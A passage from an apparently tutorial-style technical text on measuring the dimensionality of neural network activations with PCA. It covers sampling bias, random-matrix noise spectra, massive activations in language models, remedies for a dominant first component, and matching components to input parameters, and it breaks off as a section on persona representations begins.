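The error is largest for layers with many dimensions, so it narrows the differences between layers. With 200 inputs, true values of 100 and 400 are measured as 67 and 133, so a fourfold difference appears twofold. A layer with a true value of 1.2 is hardly affected.

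The approximation assumes that P, Q and the true value are large, and that overall activity is about equal across inputs and across units. Chun and colleagues derive a version for uneven vector lengths that replaces P with Pψ, where ψ is the square of the mean squared length divided by the mean fourth power of the lengths. Q is adjusted in the same way. If a tenth of the inputs have long vectors and the rest have vectors close to zero, ψ is about 0.1. Two hundred inputs then count as 20, and a true value of 100 comes out as about 17.

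Uneven vector lengths can therefore reverse the ranking of two layers. With 200 inputs, a layer with a true value of 400 and ψ = 0.2 has a measured value of about 36, while a layer with a true value of 100 and equal lengths has a measured value of 67. Language models are prone to this problem because massive activations make some token vectors far longer than others.

The error in effective rank has no equally simple formula. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) argues heuristically that this error also shrinks in proportion to one over the number of samples, but that its size depends on the whole spectrum. The PC1 share is easier to estimate when one direction dominates. With 200 independent, normally distributed inputs, a variance has a standard error of about 10 percent. For the spectrum above, an error of that size moves the PC1 share only between 89 and 91 percent.

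### A corrected participation ratio

Chun and colleagues remove most of the error by leaving out the comparisons that cause it. Without centring, and with every unit recorded, their estimate is

mean of |xᵢ|²|xⱼ|² over i ≠ j, divided by the mean of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over i ≠ j

Centring requires further terms with three and four different inputs, because the sample mean contains every input. Applying the same method to the columns corrects for having sampled only some of the units. The numerator and denominator are then each correct on average, but their ratio still has a small error. The paper shows that this error is usually negligible compared with the one the correction removes. The calculation takes about as long as the ordinary one.

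They first tested the estimator on synthetic data with a known dimension of 50 and a little noise. Its estimates stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a small error when there were very few inputs or units. For 200 inputs and 100 units, the uncorrected value would be only 29 according to the approximation above.

They then used recordings from the visual areas of mice, macaques and humans viewing natural images. Nobody knows the true dimension of these data, so they checked whether the estimate stayed constant as they discarded images or recording sites. The corrected estimate varied least in all four datasets. This test shows that the estimate is stable, which is weaker evidence than recovering a known value.

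The language-model test used Llama 3 and up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Each sentence's row in the data matrix was the last token's activation across 4,096 units. Correcting only for the sampled sentences worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for units did no better than the uncorrected formula, as expected when every unit is available. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low at every layer. Its overall pattern across layers was still right, but the correction revealed finer differences between them.

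### The spectrum of pure noise

Finite samples also create apparent structure where there is none. Suppose each of a layer's d coordinates varies independently with variance σ². Every true eigenvalue is then σ², and no direction is special. Marchenko and Pastur worked out in 1967 what the measured eigenvalues look like when d and N are both large. With c = d/N, they spread over the range from

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² to λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)²

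with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ).

*Mathematics of Data Science* illustrates this with 500 dimensions, 1,000 samples and σ² = 1. The sample eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.91, so the largest is more than thirty times the smallest, even though the true eigenvalues are all equal. The participation ratio is 333 instead of 500, which matches the approximation by Chun and colleagues. The effective rank is about 389.

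If there are more units than inputs, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are zero, where c is the ratio of units to inputs (*Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, 2026). With 768 units and 200 inputs, 74 percent are zero and the rest lie between 0.92 and 8.76, so a plot of the spectrum would look like strong compression.

A real direction is visible only if its variance is large enough to escape this range. Let the variance be ℓ along one direction and 1 along all others. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the condition

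ℓ > 1 + √c

Above this threshold, the largest measured eigenvalue approaches ℓ(1 + c/(ℓ − 1)), and the squared cosine of the angle between the measured PC1 and the real direction approaches

(1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1))

Below it, the measured PC1 is asymptotically perpendicular to the real direction, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains.

With 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples the threshold is 1.71.

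| True variance ℓ | Largest measured eigenvalue | Angle between PC1 and the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.91, the same as for noise | about 90° |
| 2.5 | 3.33 | 40° |
| 10 | 10.6 | 14° |

The textbook's simulations agree with the first two rows. At a variance of 2.5, one eigenvalue was visibly separate from the noise, but at 1.5 the histogram looked the same as for pure noise. Detecting the direction with variance 1.5 would take more than 2,000 samples. Even when an eigenvalue stands out, it is larger than the true variance and its axis is tilted away from the true direction, so matching PC1 to an input parameter takes more samples than detecting that a direction exists.

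The largest noise eigenvalue also varies a little from dataset to dataset, following the Tracy–Widom distribution. *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)*, a method for gene data, uses this distribution to test eigenvalues for significance. Using its centring and scaling formulas, the 5 percent cut-off is about 2.94 for 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples.

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this theory, treating eigenvalues inside the range as noise-like and those above it as marking structured directions relevant to the task. Ettori's *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) compresses networks by projecting them onto the directions whose eigenvalues lie above the range.

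An eigenvalue above the range shows only that the activations are not independent noise of equal variance, not that the component is relevant to a task. Activation coordinates usually have unequal variances, which alone can push eigenvalues past λ₊. Rows that are tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective N is smaller than the number of rows and the real noise range is wider. Components with eigenvalues inside the range may matter too, as Harley and colleagues' results for low-variance components suggest.

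Estimating the noise variance σ² after removing the obvious outliers keeps them from inflating the estimate. In the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 90 and a hundred of 0.1, the average eigenvalue is 0.99, almost ten times the variance of a typical direction. With 1,010 inputs, using this average as σ² would put the upper limit for noise at 1.7 instead of 0.17. A real direction with a variance of 1 would then be mistaken for noise.

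### Repeating the analysis with fewer inputs

The simplest check on sample size is to repeat the analysis on random subsets, such as an eighth, a quarter and half of the inputs, and plot each statistic against the number of inputs used. If a curve is still rising at the largest sample size, the dataset is too small. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* reports a check of this kind, in which the component count stayed between 60 and 70 as the number of examples changed.

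Plotting the inverse of the measured participation ratio against 1/P, where P is the number of inputs, should give a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the inverse of the true ratio. If the measured ratio is 50 with 100 inputs and 66.7 with 200, the inverses are 0.020 and 0.015, and the line meets the axis at 0.010, which corresponds to a true ratio of 100. Uneven vector lengths change only the slope. The corrected estimator is better for a final value, but the plot shows whether the approximation holds for the data.

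The number of inputs needed depends on the statistic. Estimating the participation ratio to within 10 percent takes about nine times as many inputs as its true value, or 900 for a value of 100, and more if the lengths are uneven. Small eigenvalues are much harder to estimate. According to the noise formula, the estimate of the smallest eigenvalue is still 19 percent too low with 100 inputs per dimension.

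### Split-half agreement

A stable spectrum doesn't guarantee stable directions. To test the directions, divide the inputs at random into halves A and B, and compute the leading k components from A as the columns of a matrix V. The share of B's variance that these components explain is

tr(Vᵀ S_B V) / tr(S_B)

where S_B is the covariance matrix of half B and tr is the sum of the diagonal. If A's components are real properties of the layer, this share should be close to what B's own leading k components explain.

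*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) reports a case in which the leading directions from one sample of text explained little of the variance in another. The paper analyzed the gradients of the loss with respect to a layer's activations in three language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The leading 128 directions from 200 text passages held about 99 percent of the total variance of the gradients in those passages, but only 5 to 7 percent in another 200. Random directions would hold about 3 percent, since the layers had 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions. The same sampling problem applies to the covariance of the activations themselves.

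Two hundred passages can fill at most 200 dimensions, so 128 well-chosen directions are bound to hold a large share of the variance. This made each half on its own seem extremely compressed. The 99 percent figure was nearly identical in both halves, but that agreement can't reveal the error, because two samples of the same size are biased by the same amount.

Principal angles are another way to compare the two sets of directions. If V_A and V_B hold the leading components of the two halves, the singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of these angles. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) repeatedly resamples its data and defines a stability score as 1 minus the average sine of the angles, so identical subspaces score 1.

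Comparing whole subspaces between the two halves of the data is safer than comparing individual components, such as PC2 with PC2. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can swap their components or rotate them into each other, while the plane they span stays almost the same. In the example spectrum, PC1 should agree almost perfectly between halves. The other hundred components have equal eigenvalues, so their individual axes are arbitrary and will differ between halves.

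Related inputs should go into the same half, because if one half contains a statement and the other a rewording of it, agreement between the halves may reflect the shared content. Lee's 85 statements, for instance, come from 17 families, and each family would need to stay in one half. When data are plentiful, drawing fresh samples is better than splitting one sample. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies PCA to a measure of how parts of a small language model respond to changes in the data, and reports the mean and spread of the loadings over ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens per dataset.

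### Untrained networks and shuffled data as baselines

Comparing a trained network with a randomly weighted one of the same design, on the same inputs, shows how much of the spectrum exists before training. In Pythia-160M, this comparison showed that training concentrates the variance in PC1. An untrained network still passes on correlations in its inputs, so its spectrum need not resemble that of pure noise.

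Some features of a spectrum come from the network's design alone. LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. In *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) prove that this leaves one direction with exactly zero variance, whatever the inputs, and they compute that direction from the learned factors alone. With random weights, it matched the measured lowest-variance direction almost perfectly in all nine LayerNorm models they tested. It was absent in five models with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average. Trained LayerNorm models had further directions with almost no variance, which could be attributed to training because the design explains only the one.

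Shuffling each column of X separately gives a noise spectrum without assuming equal variances, because it keeps each coordinate's variance but breaks the link between coordinates. Comparing the real eigenvalues with those from the shuffled data is called parallel analysis. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the variances were 17 and 8 and the eigenvalues 20 and 5. With many inputs following the same pattern, shuffling would give eigenvalues close to 17 and 8, so PC1 would explain about 68 percent of the variance just because the coordinates' variances are unequal. The correlation between the coordinates raises PC1's share to 80 percent in the original data.

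If PC1 keeps nearly all of its variance after this shuffle, a single coordinate probably produces it. PC1 depends on many coordinates that vary together if its share of the variance falls sharply. When X contains several tokens per text, the shuffle should keep each text's tokens together, because shuffling tokens individually would also destroy the dependence within texts and make the noise range too narrow.

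Shuffling the words of each text before running the network keeps the same words but removes their original order, so any part of the spectrum that remains doesn't depend on syntax. But shuffled text is unlike ordinary training data, so a change in the spectrum may partly reflect the network's response to unfamiliar input.

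## When one direction takes almost all the variance

In many transformers, PC1 accounts for more than 90 percent of the variance across individual tokens. The usual cause is a handful of massive activations on one or a few tokens in each text. These activations make a layer look severely compressed and can hide the input parameters a researcher wants to study.

### Where massive activations come from

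*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. Such activations are rare. For a short text, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B produced about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of 0.2, and the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

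In this model the massive values always occur in the same two of its 4,096 coordinates. The tokens that have them vary by model. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token does. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break does as well. In Mistral-7B and several others, so do other punctuation marks and words such as "and" or "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can overwrite these tokens with little loss because they carry little meaning.

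The large values usually appear suddenly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to the MLP step of one or two early layers. They then persist in the residual stream because each later step adds values a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, one or a few steps cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the large values last from layer 2 to about layer 30 of 32. In Phi-2 and OPT, they instead build up over many layers (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025).

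An MLP step can produce such values because, in these models, it multiplies two projections of its input together. For the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that the output at an affected coordinate is approximately

λ(s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λ is a large constant. Normalisation gives h a length of √d, so (s · h)² equals d cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. A token that points along s gets the full factor of d = 4,096, while a token at a random angle would get a factor of about 1 on average. Nearly the same s applies to every affected coordinate, so the coordinates jump together and keep a fixed ratio. The values above fit this pattern: 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7.

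Because of the fixed ratio, the affected tokens also share a direction. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token. Once the first token's vector became huge at layer 7, it pointed in almost the same direction for different inputs and kept that direction in later layers.

In later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, although these tokens carry little meaning. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks and often interpret them as letting part of the attention step contribute almost nothing.

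Massive activations work like a constant that the network depends on. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's predictions collapsed, but setting them to their average over 100 texts changed almost nothing. Their variation is small only relative to their size. The largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 across texts, while ordinary coordinates had standard deviations of around 0.5. Even if every row of X is a massive token, this variation can dominate the PCA.

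A model that already has massive activations depends on them, but researchers disagree about whether training has to produce them. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with explicit bias terms in the attention step don't develop them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million weights with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The outlier reappeared inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. These results are compatible if the network needs a constant of this kind and its location depends on the design.

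### How a few tokens determine the first component

Suppose that a fraction q of all tokens are massive and share nearly the same vector, at a distance L from the mean of the ordinary tokens. Let V be the total variance of the ordinary tokens. The total variance of all tokens is then the variance within the two groups plus the variance between them:

(1 − q)V + q(1 − q)L²

The second term lies entirely along the line that joins the two group means. Dividing it by the sum gives a lower limit for PC1's share:

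PC1 share ≥ qL² / (V + qL²)

In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values alone give the first token a length L of about 3,000. An ordinary vector with 4,096 coordinates and standard deviations near 0.5 has a typical spread √V of √4,096 × 0.5 = 32, so L is roughly a hundred times √V. If one token in 128 is massive, qL²/V is 10,000/128 = 78, and PC1 holds at least 78/79 of the variance, or about 99 percent. If L were only ten times √V, this lower bound would be 44 percent.

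A PC1 of this kind mainly separates massive tokens from ordinary ones. It may be unrelated to the parameters the researcher varied.

The formula also explains why passage length matters. If every passage has the same number of massive tokens, longer passages lower q. PC1 held 88 percent of the variance at layer 6 of Pythia-160M with 128-token passages. Its share should fall to 64 percent with passages 4 times as long, and to 31 percent with passages 16 times as long. Delisle and Tan measured 67 and 33 percent in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

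With one row per input, the effect of massive activations depends on how the tokens are pooled. Using the last token may avoid them, since it is often an ordinary one. Averaging shrinks massive values but doesn't remove them. A value of 802 on one of 50 tokens still adds 16 to the average, compared with a typical magnitude of 0.2. Centring removes this contribution if all inputs have the same length and the same massive values. But in LLaMA2-7B, a text without a full stop or line break has only two massive activations instead of four, so PC1 of the averages could separate texts by punctuation.

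### A lower bound for a single prompt

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves that one token with massive activations is enough to produce low matrix-based entropy. The paper uses this result to explain the compression valley, the drop in this entropy in the middle layers of many language models.

Let X be the uncentred matrix whose rows are the token vectors of one prompt, with x₀ as the first token. Let M = |x₀|² be the first token's squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The last ingredient is the alignment

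α = (1/R) Σ |xᵢ|² cos²θᵢ

where the sum runs over the other tokens and θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀. It is 0 if all other tokens are perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie on the same line as the first. The theorem states that the largest singular value σ₁ of X satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof uses the fact that σ₁² is the maximum of |Xv|² over all vectors v of length 1, so any such v gives a lower bound. We choose v = x₀/|x₀|, the direction of the first token. Each entry of Xv is then the projection of one token onto that direction. The first token contributes M to the sum of squares, and the other tokens each contribute |xᵢ|² cos²θᵢ, which together add αR.

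All squared singular values together add up to M + R. With c = M/R, the top share is therefore at least

p = (c + α)/(c + 1)

For a given top share, entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the remaining r − 1 directions, where r is the rank of X. This gives

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

If M/R = 9 and α = 0, the top share is at least 0.9. With rank 100, the three terms in the entropy bound are 0.095, 0.230 and 0.460, so the entropy is at most 0.78 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The maximum entropy for 100 directions is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

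A ratio of 9 requires a very long first token, because R includes every other token in the prompt. In a prompt of 100 tokens, if the others are all equally long, the first must be about 30 times as long as each of them. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same first token guarantees only that the top share is at least 47 percent.

The theorem applies to the uncentred matrix of one prompt. Centring this matrix changes little, because a single huge row shifts the mean by only 1/T of its length in a prompt of T tokens. The bound doesn't apply to a matrix with one pooled row per prompt, where each row may contain nearly the same massive vector and centring can remove most of it.

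The theorem also holds whatever the other rows contain, so the other 99 tokens could vary in as many directions as in the layer before, and the entropy would still fall because their share of the total has shrunk. The proof covers only one massive token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that with several massive tokens, the data lie close to a subspace with at most as many dimensions as massive tokens, so the entropy should still be low.

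### Tests of the explanation

To test the link, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models with 410 million to 8 billion weights on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. At each layer they measured the length of the first token's vector and the entropy of the prompt's matrix. The changes in these two quantities from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models.

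Correlating changes gives most weight to the few layers where the length jumps, so the correlation mainly shows that the entropy drops at the same layers. For Pythia-410M, comparing the measured entropy with the bounds is a stricter test. The entropy was almost exactly the theoretical maximum in the middle layers, but well below it in the early layers, which have no massive activation yet.

The effect depends on the ratio of the first token's vector length to the other tokens' lengths, and a network can change that ratio by changing either one. In Gemma 7B, all token vectors start out long, then the others shrink while the first stays long. Towards the end of most of the models, the other tokens' vectors grow until their lengths approach the first token's, and the entropy rises again.

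The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in LLaMA3 8B, in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The first token's vector is normally about a hundred times as long as the others, but after this change it stayed within twice their length. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. (The paper's text gives these values in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy.) The attention sinks also disappeared.

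Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations in several layers, and the entropy recovered fully only after the intervention covered all of those layers. In Pythia-410M, the intervention removed the compression but left the attention sinks. Massive activations therefore account for the low entropy in all three models, but attention sinks can have another cause.

### First components in ten language models

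Delisle and Tan studied the centred covariance over single tokens, which is closer to ordinary PCA. They ran Wikipedia text through ten models and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer. PC1's share of the variance ranged from about 70 percent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. It was between 93 and 97 percent in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and three of the four Pythia models.

For Pythia-160M they measured every layer. The table includes one derived column, PC2's share of the variance that remains after removing PC1.

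| Activations | PC1 | PC2 | PC2 as a share of the rest | PC1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 5% | 4.5–4.9% |
| layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 5% | 4.4–4.6% |
| layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 6% | 4.2–4.9% |
| layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 6% | 3.9–5.0% |
| layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 11% | 3.8–4.9% |
| layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% | 11% | 3.8–4.6% |
| layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 9% | 3.8–4.4% |
| layer 8 | 87.3% | 1.2% | 9% | 4.1–4.5% |
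| layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 15% | 4.0–4.5% |
| layer 11 (last) | 64.0% | 1.9% | 5% | 4.1–4.4% |
| after final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 2% | 3.9–4.1% |

PC1's share of the variance grows almost nineteenfold between the embedding and layer 4. Without PC1, the largest remaining component's share grows from 5 to 11 percent. The rest of the spectrum therefore becomes somewhat more concentrated, but by much less than the growth in the PC1 column.

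The dominant direction follows vector length almost perfectly. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between PC1 scores and vector length exceeds 0.999, both for tokens at the first position and for all others. Any other meaning for this direction can be hard to find. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a pair of learned features in Gemma 2 2B that together reproduce most of PC1, but could not readily interpret them.

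Image transformers have the same problem. In DINOv2, PC1 accounted for 96 percent of the variance across image patches, but only 4 percent in a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch.

### How a dominant component hides errors

A large PC1 also makes "variance explained" a poor measure of how well a summary describes a layer. Delisle and Tan show this with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them.

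Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction of the total is a weighted average:

unexplained (total) = w × unexplained (PC1) + (1 − w) × unexplained (rest)

PC1 is easy to reproduce, so the first term is close to zero. Rearranging gives

unexplained (rest) ≈ unexplained (total) / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, w, was 99.888 percent, so 1/(1 − w) is about 890. The autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance. Multiplying the unexplained 0.037 percent by 890 gives an estimate of 33 percent for the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1. This approximation agreed with the measured values to within 0.2 percent in all nine models tested.

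When the first principal component (PC1) takes almost all the variance, the total variance explained can hide how much of the remaining variance is missed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first 65 components together explain about 99.9 percent of the total variance, but the 64 after PC1 explain only 41 percent of the variance outside PC1. Counting the components needed to explain 99 percent of the total would give one, because PC1 alone exceeds that threshold.

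### Remedies and their costs

All of these remedies alter only the recorded activations, so they don't affect the network. They can still produce a misleading description of the layer by leaving out something the network depends on or by removing information about an input parameter along with the outlier.

The simplest approach is to drop the first token. Delisle and Tan did this and repeated the PCA, then also removed all special tokens, such as start markers.

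| Model | PC1, all tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

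Dropping the first position almost eliminates the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start token. It barely helps in Qwen and Pythia, where other tokens also have massive activations. In Gemma, only removing special tokens helps, possibly because padding moved the start token away from the first position.

If the first token is a fixed start token, dropping it loses no information about the input, because its vector can't depend on the words that follow. Without a start token, the first position holds a real word, and dropping it discards whatever the layer represents at that position.

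**Filtering by vector length** removes massive tokens at any position. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan discarded the 0.8 percent of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length, which lowered PC1's share of the variance from 99.7 to 2.9 percent. Cut-offs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result, because no token's length fell between 5 and 20 times the median. At layer 30 the gap between massive and ordinary tokens was narrower, and the cut-off of 20 removed nothing. It helps to list the discarded tokens, because they may include punctuation or words that matter to the research question.

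**Removing PC1** keeps every token. With v as the PC1 direction and x as a centred activation, the calculation is

x − (v · x)v

In Pythia-160M, removing only the first principal component (PC1) seems to be enough to make separately trained sparse autoencoders learn similar features. Delisle and Tan trained two autoencoders from different random starting points and checked how many of the 50 most important features in one also appeared in the other. The overlap was 4 percent with PC1 and 86 percent without it. Removing up to 49 more components brought no consistent improvement.

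Removing v can also remove variation among ordinary tokens. In the two-coordinate example, PC1 was the object's mass, so removing it would delete the most strongly represented parameter. Before removing PC1, a researcher should check that a small group of very long vectors produces it. The component comes from massive activations if it collapses when those tokens are dropped, and otherwise needs another explanation.

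**Normalising every token's vector** to the same length keeps all tokens and all directions. If one token in 128 is massive and the ordinary vectors point in all directions, L² and V are both 1 after scaling. By the formula above, the massive tokens then account for 1/129 of the variance, or less than 1 percent. The attention and MLP steps receive a normalised version of the stream, so this analysis is also closer to their input. However, it discards vector length, which in the five-object example included most of the difference between heavy and light objects.

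Standardising each coordinate is less suitable. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations in one coordinate are near 2,557. If one token in 128 has such an activation, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 225. Dividing by it shrinks the spread of ordinary tokens in that coordinate from 0.5 to 0.002, so they barely differ there.

Reporting the spectrum both with and without PC1 keeps all the information. For Pythia-160M at layer 4, such a report would show that PC1 explains 93 percent of the variance and that PC2 explains 11 percent of the remainder. It should also state which tokens the analysis included and whether the model received a start token, since in Gemma-2-2B the start token alone raised PC1's share from 9 to 77 percent.

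## Finding which input parameter an axis follows

Once massive activations no longer determine the spectrum, the leading components may follow input parameters. PCA doesn't use labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards which parameter, if any, each component follows. They usually read the inputs with the highest and lowest scores on an axis, correlate the scores with known parameters, measure how much of the layer's variance each parameter accounts for, and repeat the test on inputs they didn't use to name the axis.

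### From scores to a candidate name

Sorting the inputs by their score on a component puts those that differ most along it at opposite ends. Reading ten or twenty from each end usually suggests a name for the component, such as "heavy versus light". Reading some from the middle also helps, because a few odd inputs can occupy one end while the rest follow no order. A simple test of the name is to have someone use it to guess which input in each of several new pairs scores higher. If the name is right, they should guess correctly much more than half the time.

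If the inputs have labels, the researcher can calculate the correlation between scores and parameter values instead of relying on this judgement. For a parameter with categories, such as language, the researcher compares the average score of each category.

Testing many parameters produces some matches by chance. Comparing 20 parameters with five components gives 100 correlations. With 30 inputs, about five of those correlations will exceed 0.36 in absolute value even if no parameter affects the layer.

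### A parameter's share of the variance

A high correlation shows that an axis follows a parameter, but not how much of the layer's variation the parameter accounts for. To measure that, regress every coordinate of the activations on the parameter z and add up the variance of the fitted values:

share(z) = Σⱼ cov(xⱼ, z)² / (var(z) × Σⱼ var(xⱼ))

In the two-coordinate example, mass takes the value 1 for heavy, 0 for medium and −1 for light. Its variance is 1 and its covariances with the two coordinates are 4 and 2, so its share is (16 + 4)/25, or 80 percent.

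The same share follows from the components. If pₖ is component k's share of the variance and rₖ is the correlation between its scores and z, then

share(z) = Σₖ pₖrₖ²

A parameter that has a correlation of 0.9 with a component holding 5 percent of the variance, and is correlated with no other component, accounts for only about 4 percent of the total variance.

Some parameters need several columns of numbers, such as one per category. The regression then uses all of them together, and the share is

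1 − Σᵢ|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|² / Σᵢ|xᵢ − x̄|²

where x̂ᵢ is the fitted activation vector of input i and x̄ is the mean.

Many papers run the regression in the opposite direction and predict the parameter from the activations. That measures how well one can read the parameter from the layer, which is different from the parameter's share. In the example, speed has a share of only 20 percent, but the activations predict speed perfectly.

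The shares of variance explained by each parameter add up to the total explained only if the parameters are uncorrelated. Suppose mass and speed have a correlation of 0.6, and the layer responds to them along perpendicular directions with variances of 20 and 5, respectively. Mass predicts 0.6² = 36 percent of the variance in speed, so regressing on mass alone explains the 20 from mass plus 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 from speed, or 21.8 of the total variance of 25.

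| Parameter | Share on its own | Share added after the other |
|---|---|---|
| mass | 87.2% | 51.2% |
| speed | 48.8% | 12.8% |

The shares in the first column add up to 136 percent because both include the same 36 percent, which can't be attributed to either parameter from the data. Reporting both columns shows the overlap, and using a grid of inputs with uncorrelated parameters avoids it.

A parameter's large share of the variance also doesn't show that the network relies on it, since simple features can take up more variance than complex ones even when the network uses both equally.

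### Confirming the match on held-out inputs

Even a meaningless label accounts for some variance by chance. A single-column parameter whose values are randomly shuffled among N inputs accounts for 1/(N − 1) of the variance on average. A shuffled category with g levels accounts for (g − 1)/(N − 1) on average, so ten random groups of five inputs each would account for about 18 percent.

Fitting the regression on some inputs and computing the share on others removes this advantage. A meaningless label then has a held-out share around zero, often slightly negative. As with split-half tests, rewordings of the same text belong on the same side of the split.

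A random split doesn't reveal a quirk that runs through the whole dataset. If every text about heavy objects uses the word "massive", an axis that follows the word rather than their weight will still pass the test. Holding out whole templates, topics or ranges of values is a stricter test.

### A network with known hidden factors

Researchers rarely know which quantities a network should represent. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the training data themselves. They ran five small random processes, which they call factors, side by side. Each factor had a hidden state and emitted one of three or four symbols at every step. They replaced each combination of five symbols with a single token, giving 432 possible tokens, so nothing in the input showed that there were five factors. Small transformers then learned to predict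 the next token.

To predict well, a network must track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden states. Two numbers are enough for each factor, so tracking the factors separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Tracking every combination of states jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, of which 135 would hold 95 percent of the variance.

Before training, explaining 95 percent of the variance took about 100 components. After training, the number settled at 11, or at 10 when the factors depended on one another in a chain. The main model has only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint version, but models with 480 dimensions showed the same tendency.

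A count near 10 doesn't show which dimensions belong to which factor. Three of the factors had identical settings, so their variances may be close, and in that case PCA on all the data could mix them. Shai and colleagues therefore ran a separate PCA for each factor:

1. Fix the symbols of four factors and generate many sequences in which only the fifth varies.
2. Subtract the mean activation of this set, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors.
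3. Repeat for many settings of the fixed factors, pool the results and run PCA.

For every factor, the first two components held far more variance than the rest. Shai and colleagues then projected the activations onto each factor's two components, regressed that factor's true state on the projections, and recovered most of the expected geometry. Someone with a simulator can do the same for mass by fixing the speed, varying the mass and centring the activations within each speed.

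To test whether the factors occupied perpendicular subspaces, they computed the overlap of each pair:

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ cos²θᵢ

where θᵢ are the principal angles between the subspaces and k is the dimension of the smaller one. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. It was substantial before training and dropped markedly for all ten pairs, but only for the first two components of each factor.

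They also found that the five factors needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when pooled, and took this as a sign of approximate orthogonality. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because dimensions also add up for directions that aren't perpendicular. For example, two lines 60 degrees apart span two dimensions, but their overlap is 0.25.

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues randomly replaced some of the tokens, so that tracking the factors separately lost useful information. The networks still dropped to about 10 dimensions early in training, though with heavy noise they later used more. A low number of dimensions can therefore reflect how networks learn as well as the structure of the data.

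### The Assistant Axis

Personas, the characters that a language model can adopt, have no such answer key. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied them in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as "jester", "consultant" and "ghost", and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses per role.

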